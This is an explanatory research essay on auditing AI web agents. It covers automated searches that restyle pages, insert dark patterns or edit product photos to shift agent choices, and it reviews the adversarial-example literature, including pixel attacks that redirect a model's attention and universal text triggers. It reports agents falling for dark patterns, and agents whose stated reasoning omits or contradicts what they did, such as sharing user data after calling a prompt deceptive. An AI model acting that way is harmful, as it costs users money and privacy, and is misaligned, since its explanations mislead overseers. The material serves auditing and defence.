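# Using automated search for manipulative interfaces to find out what AI web agents rely on

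## Web agents, manipulative pages and three meanings of "attends to"

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types or buys on a user's behalf. If a user asks for the best air fryer, the agent looks through a shop's products, picks one and pays. Its choice can depend on things that have little to do with air fryers. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saved real pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR, and restyled one selected item on each page without changing its text. One of their agents ran on GLM-4.1V, a small vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. This agent clicked the selected item in 28% of trials on the original pages and in 77% when the item was on a green card.

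Yu and colleagues tested a fixed list of 48 such changes. A program could instead search for changes by repeatedly rewriting the page and keeping the rewrites that alter the agent's choice. Researchers have begun to run such searches, hoping that the successful changes will show which features of a page an agent's decisions depend on. A feature here means any property of the input that could affect the model's output, such as the size of a card or the warmth of the light in a photo. How well the searches can show this depends partly on what it means for an agent to "attend to" a feature, and partly on what input the agent receives.

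### What an agent receives and how it acts

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined popular academic and commercial agents in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* and found that all of them use the same cycle of observing, planning and acting. Software around the model, called the scaffold, collects data about the current page and puts it into a prompt with the user's goal and some instructions about format. It sends the prompt to the model and carries out the action the model returns. The cycle repeats until the model marks the task as complete. By this definition, a chatbot that only fetches the text of a page is not a web agent, because it cannot take actions such as adding an item to a cart.

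The page data come in several forms. A screenshot shows the visible part of the page; in the tests by Yu and colleagues, it measured 1280 by 1200 pixels, and each scroll moved the view by 600 pixels. HTML is the page's source code. The accessibility tree is a condensed outline that browsers generate for assistive technology. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, describes it as a model of the on-screen content in which each node holds information about one element. *TimeWarp* (2026), another benchmark, prints an early Wikipedia home page in all three forms. A link that takes a whole tag in the HTML appears in the tree as just a number, the word "link", its label and a note that it is clickable.

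Many scaffolds also draw numbered marks on the screenshot, one per page element, so that the model can answer "click 3". The main agent that Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) built for *DECEPTICON*, a test environment with 700 web tasks, works this way. It can click, type, scroll, wait, go back or give a final answer. Other agents give the pixel coordinates of each click. OpenAI's developer documentation lists nine actions for its computer-use tool, including clicking, dragging and pressing keys. Developers should return a new screenshot after each batch of actions, and they can also supply their own tools that return page text or inspect the page's structure.

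*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) sorts agents by their main input channel. Skyvern works mostly from screenshots, Browser Use from HTML, and WebSurfer from the accessibility tree with marks added. The sorting is rough, since Cuvin and colleagues classify Browser Use as working from marks.

An agent can rely only on what its channel shows it. A green background appears in a screenshot and perhaps in the styling code, but not in lines like those *TimeWarp* prints from the accessibility tree, so an agent that reads only those lines cannot depend on the colour. The channel's effect also depends on the model. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that stronger commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 did better on web tasks with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open models often did worse. A finding about an agent therefore describes the particular model and scaffold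 tested.

Marks also influence what a model chooses. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) asked three current models to choose from images of a shelf with twelve products, each labelled with a letter from A to L. They rotated the products through every position and varied the order of the letters to separate the effects of product, position and letter. Labelling a product A multiplied its odds of being chosen by 2.3 to 8.8, compared with an average letter in the same position. All three models also favoured the top shelf over the bottom one far more than human shoppers do. So an agent that picks the top-left product, labelled A, may be responding to the product, its position or its letter.

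### Manipulative interfaces and dark patterns

A manipulative interface is a page whose presentation shifts a choice without changing what is on offer. The green card qualifies, although nobody designed it to deceive. Presentation can also carry information, and *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), an audit of shopping models, addresses this difficulty. A line such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" is evidence about the product if it is true, so a model that prefers the product may be reasoning sensibly. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" state the same fact, so a preference between those two can only come from the wording. Of these examples, only the reworded fact is a clear case of manipulation by presentation. Buecheler and colleagues raised the price of the product with the favourable wording until the model picked it only half the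 time, and the resulting premium was among the largest in the audit.

A dark pattern is a manipulative interface designed to deceive or pressure users, such as a paid extra with its box already ticked. Cuvin and colleagues require that it be deceptive or manipulative, intentional, and part of the interface itself. This excludes clumsy design, which isn't intentional, and phishing messages, which aren't part of the interface. Ersoy and colleagues give the example of a pop-up for a free trial, with a prominent blue button that leads to a later charge and a small "x" that closes the window. Dark patterns differ from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the model in the page. The pop-up contains no hidden instructions, and its designer meant it to influence people.

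Cuvin and colleagues use six kinds, adapted from an earlier scheme that Mathur and colleagues published in 2019.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Sneaking | The shop adds premium shipping to the order unless the buyer unticks a box |
| Urgency | A countdown timer runs beside an offer that will still be there tomorrow |
| Misdirection | The option to decline is grey and looks disabled, but it works |
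| Social proof | A notice of doubtful origin counts the people viewing the item |
| Obstruction | Signing up takes a click, and cancelling takes a phone call |
| Forced action | The site demands an account before it will show its products |

Ersoy and colleagues group dark patterns differently, into five categories. Two of these, "interface interference" and "social engineering", cover much of what the table lists as misdirection, urgency and social proof. In *DECEPTICON* the user's task always remains possible and the agent can always avoid the trap, even under forced action, so falling for it is a real choice. Each of the 600 tasks on purpose-built sites has a twin page without the dark pattern, so the experimenters can attribute a difference in behaviour to the pattern rather than to a hard task.

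Newer agents still have this problem. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a version of GPT-5.6 bought the best product in all 60 runs in a clean test shop. It did so in 38 runs when only sponsored placement was added, and in 59 when only scarcity and social-proof messages were added. An auditor would therefore learn little from hearing that a model is "manipulable" without also learning which tactics work on it.

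### Three things "attends to" can mean

Someone who says an agent attends to a coloured card might mean that changing the card's colour changes what the agent chooses, that the model's attention weights on the card are high, or that the agent mentions the card when it explains its choice. Researchers measure these in different ways, and one can be true when the others are not.

Reliance is how much the model's choice changes when one feature changes and everything else stays fixed. For GLM-4.1V and the green card, the difference in click rates is 0.77 − 0.28 = 0.49. Measuring reliance only requires showing the agent two pages many times, so it can be done with closed commercial models too. It doesn't show how the feature affects the choice. The green card might make the item easier to find among its neighbours, or it might resemble the highlight that shops put on recommended products, and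 the difference would be 0.49 in either case.

An attention weight is a number inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models. A transformer breaks its input into tokens, which are small pieces of text or image, and each attention weight sets how much one token draws on another. A single output token has a set of weights for every attention head in every layer, so any measure of "where the model is looking" summarises many numbers. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, use the share of the output's attention to the screenshot that goes to one product's image. They can compute this share without checking which product the agent picked. They can also raise it by making faint changes to the pixels, then see whether the agent's choice shifts to that product. Both require access to the model's internals, which companies with closed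 models do not give.

Stated reasoning is the text in which an agent explains its choice, before or after acting. Yu and colleagues had a second language model read this text and record whether it named the target item. For GLM-4.1V, the green card nearly tripled clicks, but mentions of the item fell only from 41.4% to 39.8%. If both rates cover the same trials, then in at least 37% of them the agent clicked the item without naming it in its reasoning. For Qwen3-VL, another small open model, a slight blur on the product photo cut clicks from 32% to 6%, while mentions stayed at about 55%.

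Those cases are striking, but across the whole set of changes Yu and colleagues report that clicks and mentions generally rise together, so the reasoning text is some guide to behaviour. Two details of the set-up make it weaker evidence about features. The evaluator checked only whether the text named an item, not whether it named a feature such as the item's colour. The prompt also told the agent to begin each thought by listing every item on the screen, so some mentions result from that instruction rather than from anything about the product.

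In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin and colleagues asked an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy the best air fryer, and showed it a pop-up urging it to secure "Air Fryer B" before the item was gone forever. With 256 reasoning tokens, the model dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought a different air fryer. With about 16,000, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible clue that the product was worthwhile and bought Air Fryer B. The reasoning in the second case mentions the pop-up, but this is a single run, and a model can cite a reason that made no difference to its choice. Showing that the pop-up caused the purchase would take repeated runs with and without it.

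Other traces in the same work show no link between what the agent mentions and what it chooses. In one type of failure, the shop slips a donation into the cart and the agent pays it without mentioning it. In another, an agent met a consent question with a double negative, correctly called it deceptive, and then chose the answer that shared the user's data.

A search over pages directly measures only what the agent relies on, because the program records only the pages shown and the choices made. If the search finds that the agent picks a green card, showing that the model's attention moved to the card would require examining its attention weights, and showing that the agent knew the card affected its choice would require studying what it wrote.

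### The proposal

The fullest version of this search so far is in *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to single images rather than whole pages. The search starts from a photo of a product, a house, a job candidate or a hotel. A language model writes an editing instruction, an image-editing model carries it out, and a judge model, whose choices guide the search, compares the new version with the old one. The program keeps the winner, uses feedback to write the next instruction, and stops when new edits no longer win consistently. Edits may change how an item is presented but not what it is, because otherwise an edit could win by swapping in a better product. The permitted edits are ordinary and visible, such as a new background or softer light, whereas adversarial examples in computer vision usually rely on changes that people barely notice. *Visual Persuasion*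 then treats the judge model's choices as economists treat purchases, as evidence of preferences that the chooser need not be able to state. On web pages, the same loop would edit colours, card sizes, layout and wording.

Automated search can cover more features than a fixed list, which tests only those its makers thought of. Cherep and colleagues point out that collecting natural images and hoping they vary in the right ways is slow and may miss what matters. The judge's choices guide the search, but it can find only features that the editing model proposes.

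The value of the winners depends on three questions. The first is whether they reveal which features the agent relies on. A winning photo may have warmer light, a wooden table and a tighter crop, and any of these could have made it win, alone or together. The second is how the results relate to interpretability methods, which study the computation inside a model. These methods might explain why a colour matters, or they might point to a different feature from the one the search suggested. The third is whether the patterns hold for people. If the same pages also sway shoppers, the search may have rediscovered persuasive design that works on both people and models. If not, it has found something particular to the model, which a human reviewer could easily miss.

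## What adversarial examples revealed about image classifiers

Since 2013, computer vision researchers have searched for alterations to photos that change the answer of an image classifier, a network that assigns each photo to a class such as "dog" or "truck". They have also argued about what the successful alterations reveal. Most of this work dates from before 2022 and used networks far smaller than those inside today's web agents, but it raised a doubt that also applies to manipulative web pages found by automated search. A successful change might reveal something the model uses on ordinary inputs, or only a quirk that ordinary inputs never trigger.

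### Small changes and wrong answers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image x that a network f classified correctly, picked a wrong class l, and looked for the smallest change r to the pixel values that made f(x + r) = l. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for class l, which falls as the network becomes more confident in l. This method produced adversarial examples for every network they studied. They changed randomly chosen photos so that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled them "ostrich". They magnified the changes tenfold to display them.

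Most later work turns the problem round. It sets a small limit ε on the size of the change δ and looks for the most damaging change within that limit:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct class and L is the loss for that class, which rises as the network's answer gets worse. To push the network towards a particular wrong class, an experimenter minimises the loss for that class instead. The usual method, projected gradient descent, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that helps, trims the total change back to the limit, and repeats.

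Random noise has nothing like this effect, as Szegedy and colleagues showed on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Changes computed for one network made a separately trained, smaller network misread 20.3% of the digits, while larger random noise caused it no errors. Many of the changes also worked on networks trained on a completely different set of digit images, so their effect was unlikely to be an accident of a single training run.

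Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that needs only arithmetic. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and 150,000 inputs, the total moves by 10.5, although each input has moved by only 0.007. Neural networks, they argued, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work in one step:

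δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

In their best-known example, a change of this kind with ε = 0.007 made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, people could still read the altered digits, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found evidence against the linear explanation, since networks behaved less linearly along these attack directions than along random ones.

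A smaller experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, which bears more directly on web pages, used a linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s. The best attack on such a model can be calculated directly from its weights, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The attack pattern shows exactly whether each pixel pushes the model toward a 3 or a 7, but a person looking at it cannot readily see that it has anything to do with those digits. A search can therefore find precisely what a model relies on without the people running the search understanding what it found.

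Goodfellow and colleagues argued that classifiers had built a "Potemkin village", a façade that holds up on natural images but fails elsewhere, without learning the concepts behind the labels. If this fully explained adversarial examples, they would show that a model is fragile but reveal little about how it handles ordinary photos.

### An experiment with deliberately wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that attacks work by reversing features that are useful but not robust. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image is. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class, so that the average of y × f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after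 an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. A useful but non-robust feature helps on ordinary photos, but a tiny change can reverse it. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not penalize it for using such features.

Their main experiment had six steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes.
2. Choose a target class for each training photo. In one version the target is random. In the other it follows a fixed rule, for example that every dog gets the target "frog" and every frog gets "horse".
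3. Change each photo slightly, until the classifier assigns it to the target class. To a person, the dog still looks like a dog.
4. Label the changed photo with the target class, so that the dog now counts as a frog.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these photos and labels only.
6. Test the new network on unaltered photos with their correct labels.

They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photos. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on normal test photos.

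| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photos, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photos, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The version with the fixed rule scores lower than the version with random targets, but it is stronger evidence because every visible cue in its training images pointed to a wrong answer. A network that learned from shapes would have learned to call frogs horses and scored close to zero. The new network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the faint changes. Those changes therefore contained features that people cannot see but that also predict the class of ordinary images.

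This could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photos tend to learn the same faint patterns, so a change that reverses a pattern for one will reverse it for the other. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five kinds of network on the relabelled photos. The original attacks worked more often on the kinds that learned more from those photos.

In a companion experiment, they rebuilt the training photos to keep only the features used by an attack-resistant network, and ordinary training on these photos produced a partly resistant network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Training on the relabelled photos gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets, close to the original result, and 33.4% with the fixed rule, about ten points below the original. The rebuilt photos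 helped only against weak attacks. At a limit of 3/255 of the pixel range, the network trained on them kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while a network trained directly on attacked photos kept 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues found that the rebuilt photos still contained non-robust features.

Ilyas and colleagues also argued that as long as a model relies on features people cannot perceive, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A search limited to changes that people can describe will produce findings they can describe, but it may miss part of what drives the model's choices.

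### Leaks, copies and bugs

In August 2019, the journal *Distill* published several critical comments on the experiment, with replies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the changes might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by only 0.1. The attack cannot reverse the feature, but pushing photos towards random targets still gives it a slight correlation with the new labels, and a network could learn from that. Goh found that such leakage could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random targets. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that the version with a fixed rule guards against this, because its visible features strongly predict the wrong label and a small leak cannot outweigh them.

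Eric Wallace, another commenter, suggested that the new network was copying the old one, since the old network had determined which changes went with which labels. Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed. A classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass as a frog, and a new network trained on such labels will learn the same association. But copying a feature improves accuracy on real photos only if the feature is useful there, and they were claiming that the copied features are useful.

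The most important objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built attacks that contain no useful features. Nakkiran trained ten more networks for the same task and searched for changes that would push the attacked network to the target class while leaving the other ten correct. The search minimised

L(attacked network, target class) + average of L(other networks, correct class)

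These changes succeeded against the attacked network about 99% of the time. On a freshly trained network, they produced the target class in only 0.8% or 1.7% of cases, depending on how Nakkiran measured the size of a change, compared with 52.1% and 82.5% respectively for standard attacks. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new changes, accuracy on normal photos fell to between 2% and 3% because the new networks had learned to give the visible shapes the wrong labels.

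Nakkiran also built a case in which faint predictive patterns could not explain adversarial examples. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve this and withstand very large changes to the images. But when a network was trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the training data, so the weakness came from overfitting rather than from the images.

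Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. They argued that fixing the bugs would leave the features in place. They also noted that Nakkiran's changes did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, which strengthened the case for a link between transfer and useful features. By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed that both kinds of adversarial example exist.

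Crawford and colleagues have since measured how often attacks exploit quirks of one network rather than patterns that other networks share. They trained four copies of a network from different random starting points and checked how much each successful attack on the original also changed the copies' outputs. On their scale, 0 means no change, and 1 means a change as large as the difference between two ordinary photos from the two classes. At a limit of 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.10, which means they mostly exploited quirks of the original network. At 8/255, only 0.2% scored that low, because the larger limit let the search reach patterns that the copies shared.

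They also flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the attacked images. Images attacked with standard methods, here with a limit of 16/255, kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of those attacked with Nakkiran's method went back to their correct label. Small, irrelevant changes to an image are therefore an easy way to tell the two kinds of attack apart.

### Artefacts and overlapping features

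A pattern can also come from how a thing is observed rather than from the thing itself. The horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch although its note stays the same. The effect is regular, and someone who understands it can work out the train's speed from it, but someone who doesn't will wrongly conclude that the horn's note changed. Neural networks might create similar artefacts as they process images, and these could predict the class and transfer to other networks that process images similarly. The relabelling experiment does not exclude this, because it shows only that the patterns are predictive. The range of models tested was also narrow. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objected that Ilyas and colleagues had tested the features' usefulness only on networks trained on labelled photos.

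Screenshot processing is an obvious source of artefacts in web agents. If a scaffold shrinks each screenshot before the model receives it, large type may win because small type becomes unreadable. The finding would be true of that agent, but it would not show that large type influences the model when small type is also readable.

More recent work traces adversarial examples to the way networks store information. A layer of a network represents properties of an image as directions in a space of numbers called activations. If the layer has 20 numbers and must represent 100 properties, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so they overlap. Researchers call this packing superposition. When the network reads off property j, it gets

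a_j + the sum over all other properties i of a_i × (v_i · v_j)

where a_j is the actual strength of property j, v_j is its direction, and v_i · v_j measures how much the directions of i and j overlap. An ordinary photo contains few of the properties at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can add a trace of many properties, choosing each so that its overlap pushes the reading the same way.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training networks to resist attacks reduced their superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether resistance reduces superposition, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition directly in such a network. They measured superposition indirectly,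 by training a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to break the classifier's activations into separate features. It did this more accurately for attack-resistant classifiers, which fits the toy network results. To explain the relabelling result, Gorton and Lewis propose that attacks combine overlapping traces of useful features, so a new network can learn from them.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps to calculate the best attack on small networks with fewer dimensions than classes. The calculated attacks pointed in nearly the same direction as those found by gradient search, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is identical. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The overlaps also predicted whether attacks transferred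 between networks. Only 5% transferred when the inputs for different classes were independent and each network arranged its directions in its own way, compared with 98% when strong correlations in the data forced all the networks into the same arrangement.

Larger image classifiers showed the same pattern, but mainly when they had few dimensions in which to represent the classes. In one example, a change that turned a truck into a car also lowered the network's score for "horse" and raised it for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps. Across attacks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.89 when the network represented ten classes in two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only cause.

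This account makes it harder to explain why a change wins. Adding a trace of "ship" to a photo of a truck can help make the network classify it as a car, even if the network doesn't treat ships as evidence of cars in any normal photo. Similarly, a wooden table might help a product photo win because the model's representation of the table overlaps with its representation of something else. The agent would still rely on the table, since changing the table would change its choice, but "the agent prefers wooden tables" would be a poor explanation. This problem should be less common with ordinary-looking edits than with pixel attacks, which Stevinson and colleagues expect to combine features in ways that natural images do not.

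### Changes that people can describe

Pixel-level changes that look like noise sometimes have meaning. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes computed for several networks, and in one case a frog-shaped pattern appeared. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argued that non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, and so may be easier to interpret than the noise suggests. Still, nobody could tell by looking at a typical pixel attack what it revealed about the network.

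In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by adjusting the internal activations of BigGAN, an image generator, instead of adjusting pixels. The generator then drew a patch to insert into a photo. Because it had learned to draw realistic images, its patches tended to contain recognisable shapes. The search looked for a single patch that worked on many photos, in many positions and under many distortions, so the patch could not exploit the details of one photo.

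In one case, Casper and colleagues tried to make ResNet50, a standard classifier, label bees as flies. A patch made by the older pixel method had a busy texture with no clear objects in it. The generator's patch showed coloured circles, which suggested that the network mistakes a bee for a fly when there are colourful balls nearby. But the patch might have worked through some hidden pattern unrelated to the circles. To check, they looked for an ordinary object with a similar appearance and pasted a photo of a traffic light into a photo of a bee. The network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

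They call this a copy/paste attack, and it is the closest precedent for testing a winning web page. Nobody had tuned the pixels of the traffic light, so a hidden pattern left by the search cannot explain the result. Pasting in a relevant picture does not always work. In a separate comparison that used small pictures of the target class as patches, the network's average confidence in that class was only 0.24%. The traffic light test does not isolate the effect of the circles, because a traffic light also has a dark casing and an upright shape. Separating these features would take further pictures, such as coloured balls without the casing.

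The method also depends on a person noticing the motif and thinking of a matching object. For most of the associations, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten candidate objects and displayed the six of 50 photos in which the classifier's confidence in the target class rose most. The examples therefore show that the associations exist, but not how often they matter. The associations also depended on the starting photo. Patches that made the classifier label traffic lights as flies looked different from patches that made it label bees as flies, so it would have been too broad to conclude that the classifier associates circles with flies in general. Similarly, a green card might make a web agent more likely to choose an air fryer but have no effect on its choice of hotel.

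Browne and Swift argue in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally the same. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan had their income been higher. Browne and Swift argue that the difference is semantic and depends on whether the change means something to people. People can make sense of "higher income", but not of a slight shift in each of thousands of pixels.

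Adversarial changes to text are made in units that people can already read. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short sequences of tokens that push a language model towards a chosen output when added to any input. One of their tests used SNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where it does follow, triggers cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. The triggers also worked on other models, although the search had used the internals of only one. Like the patches, they were informative because people could read them and because they worked on many inputs, which showed how the model behaved in general as well as on single examples. They confirmed that SNLI models exploit biases in the dataset, and they helped to diagnose the shortcuts that reading-comprehension models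 use.

### What has to hold for web pages

The precedent applies only if people can describe the changes and the description covers what changed. People can describe the edits in *Visual Persuasion*, but an image-editing model can alter pixels all over a photo while it softens the light, so the description may miss some changes. A search that keeps the most successful edits could then favour a texture that nobody notices. Edits to a page's code are less prone to this problem, because the code shows exactly which colour or size changed.

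Someone then has to test the description by making the named change in another way. If warm light seems to explain why a photo won, an experimenter can warm the original with ordinary photo software and see whether the agent's choice changes. Like pasting in the traffic light, this excludes whatever else the search put into the winning version. Without such a test, the claim that the agent favours warm light is only a hypothesis, as was the claim that colourful balls produce the label "fly" before the traffic light test.

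The model must also use the feature beyond the pages on which the search found it. Ilyas and colleagues could show this by training new networks on the altered photos, but an auditor cannot retrain a closed commercial model. Their notion of usefulness is also hard to apply here, because a photo of a frog has a correct label but there is no such label for whether a green card is a good reason to buy an air fryer. An auditor can instead test the change on products and pages not used in the search, and under small shifts in layout. The bugs in image classifiers tended to disappear under similar disturbances.

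The work on image classifiers offers little assurance that a search on web pages will avoid bugs. Crawford and colleagues found that gradient-guided attacks tend to find patterns that separately trained copies of a network share, at least once the limit on the change is large enough, but a search on a closed agent has no gradients to use. Testing a change on other agents gives some evidence of whether it exploits a bug, but a failure to transfer is hard to interpret. Nakkiran's bugs failed to transfer between networks trained for the same task on the same photos. Commercial agents differ from one another in training data, instructions and scaffolds, so a change that works on only one of them may still reflect a stable preference of that agent.

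## Defining the choice, the permitted edits and the measure of success

Before running a search, researchers have to decide what the agent will choose between, which changes the program may make, what must stay the same and how to score the result. These decisions limit what researchers can learn from a winning page, whatever algorithm finds it.

Let x₀ be the original page or photo, and let an edit e turn it into e(x₀). Given a task, the agent picks the item being edited with probability P. The search looks for the permitted edit with the highest P, and the effect of that edit is P with the edit minus P without it. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built this idea into a tool called ABxLab, which sits between a website and the agent and alters each page before the agent receives it. The rest of the site works as usual.

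### The task

The simplest task is a forced choice between two items. Buecheler and colleagues showed a model text cards for two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and asked for one word, "Left" or "Right". ABxLab sets up a similar choice in a browser, with two product pages open in separate tabs. The trial ends when the agent adds either product to the cart or has taken ten actions. In successive versions of the experiment, Cherep and colleagues used pairs with similar ratings and prices, then equal ratings, then equal ratings and equal prices.

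Matching the products removes the best reasons for preferring one, which makes weak influences visible. But the result may then describe only how the agent breaks ties. In the audit by Buecheler and colleagues, GPT-4o chose a product in 99% of trials when its description included the sentence "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing," but stopped choosing it once its price was about 2% higher.

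In a grid of products, an edit can also succeed by making the item easier to notice, which hardly matters when there are only two products. Yu and colleagues always edited the first item in their grids, where agents click most, so their results may not hold for items further down.

A multi-step errand is closest to real use. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin and colleagues gave agents up to 15 steps to finish a task and recorded both whether the agent reached the user's goal and whether it triggered the dark pattern. An agent running on GPT-5 reached the goal in 26% of attempts and triggered the pattern in 71%. Both measures are needed because a buyer can get the right flowers and also an unwanted vase. Human participants reached the goal in 81% of attempts and triggered the pattern in 31%, so at least 12% of their attempts did both.

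An errand shows whether a manipulation still works when the agent can plan and look again, but not at which step it influenced the agent. It also needs many model calls per trial, while a forced choice can need only one. A sensible compromise is to search on pairs and then test the most successful manipulations in grids and errands.

### The edit space

The edit space is the set of changes the search is allowed to make. Existing work uses five main kinds.

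| Edit space | What may change | What a win can point to | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Every pixel, by an amount people barely notice | Sensitivity to patterns that people usually cannot name | Ordinary design choices |
| Photo edits | Background, light, framing, props | Visual qualities of the photo | Wording, price, page layout |
| Style sheet | Colour, size, font and position of an item's card | Specific display settings | Wording, content of the photo |
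| Text | Added or reworded sentences | Claims and phrasings | Appearance |
| Whole page | Pop-ups, pre-ticked boxes, extra steps | Tactics that work on the agent | Which part of the tactic worked |

A search can only find effects of features it is allowed to change. Yu and colleagues changed style sheets, so they could discover that card colour matters more than font, but not that customer numbers have an effect. Buecheler and colleagues could detect an effect of customer numbers but had no way to detect one of colour. Neither study therefore shows that the strongest feature it found is the strongest influence on the agent.

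Testing too few sentences within a category can mislead just as badly. On a coffee machine, the line "Recommended by audio experts" offset a price increase of only 1.9% before GPT-4o switched to the rival product, while "Recommended by coffee experts" offset 21.6%. A search limited to the first sentence would have suggested that expert recommendations barely matter. Buecheler and colleagues raise the same concern about their finding that scarcity has little effect, since they tested only one scarcity sentence in the main audit.

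With photo edits, the search also depends on what the language model proposes. In *Visual Persuasion*, the starting instruction for hotels was to make the space "more appealing to travelers", which steers proposals towards conventional advertising. If a feature is missing from the winning edits, it may not affect the choices of the model being tested, or the search may never have tried it. An experimenter can find out which by adding the feature by hand and measuring the result.

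Cherep and colleagues passed every original photo through the same image editor before the search, so that both versions in a comparison had been machine-processed. This only partly limits the effect of unintended traces from the editor, because the winning version has usually gone through it more often.

Whole-page edits are more realistic, but each one changes several features at once. *DECEPTICON* had a model write a site and an agent try it, then used the result to make the dark pattern harder to avoid. It stopped after one round to avoid fitting the patterns to that agent, and human reviewers discarded almost 70% of the generated tasks. *SusBench* (2025) instead injects nine types of dark pattern into live consumer sites, with 313 tasks on 55 sites. Most of its 29 human participants did not notice the additions. If an agent accepts a pre-ticked extra on such a page, the cause could be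 the default, the wording or the position of the box.

### The identity constraint

The identity constraint is the rule that an edit may not change what the item is. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues write it as a test I(x, x₀), which equals 1 if two images show the same thing and 0 if they do not. The permitted images are

C(x₀) = all images x for which I(x, x₀) = 1

and the search solves

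maximise U(x) subject to x being in C(x₀)

where U(x) is how strongly the judge model favours the image.

A second model could reject edits that change the item, or software could require a minimum similarity to the original. Cherep and colleagues mostly relied on telling the image editor to keep the item unchanged, and checked the results afterwards. They asked participants to match 400 original photos with their edited versions, in sets of ten. Two participants attempted each match, and both failed on 11 pairs (2.75%). Ten of those pairs showed people, and one showed a frying pan that closely resembled another pan in the set.

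That check shows that the edited items are recognisable, but they can still be better offers than the originals. A house with a new swimming pool is easy to match to its original, and a sensible buyer would pay more for it. Pools, fire pits and outdoor kitchens appeared in the winning house photos, and the hotel prompts even included an instruction for the judge to comment on amenities. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that such additions could rationally make an item more attractive, and that the boundary between presentation and substance can be fuzzy.

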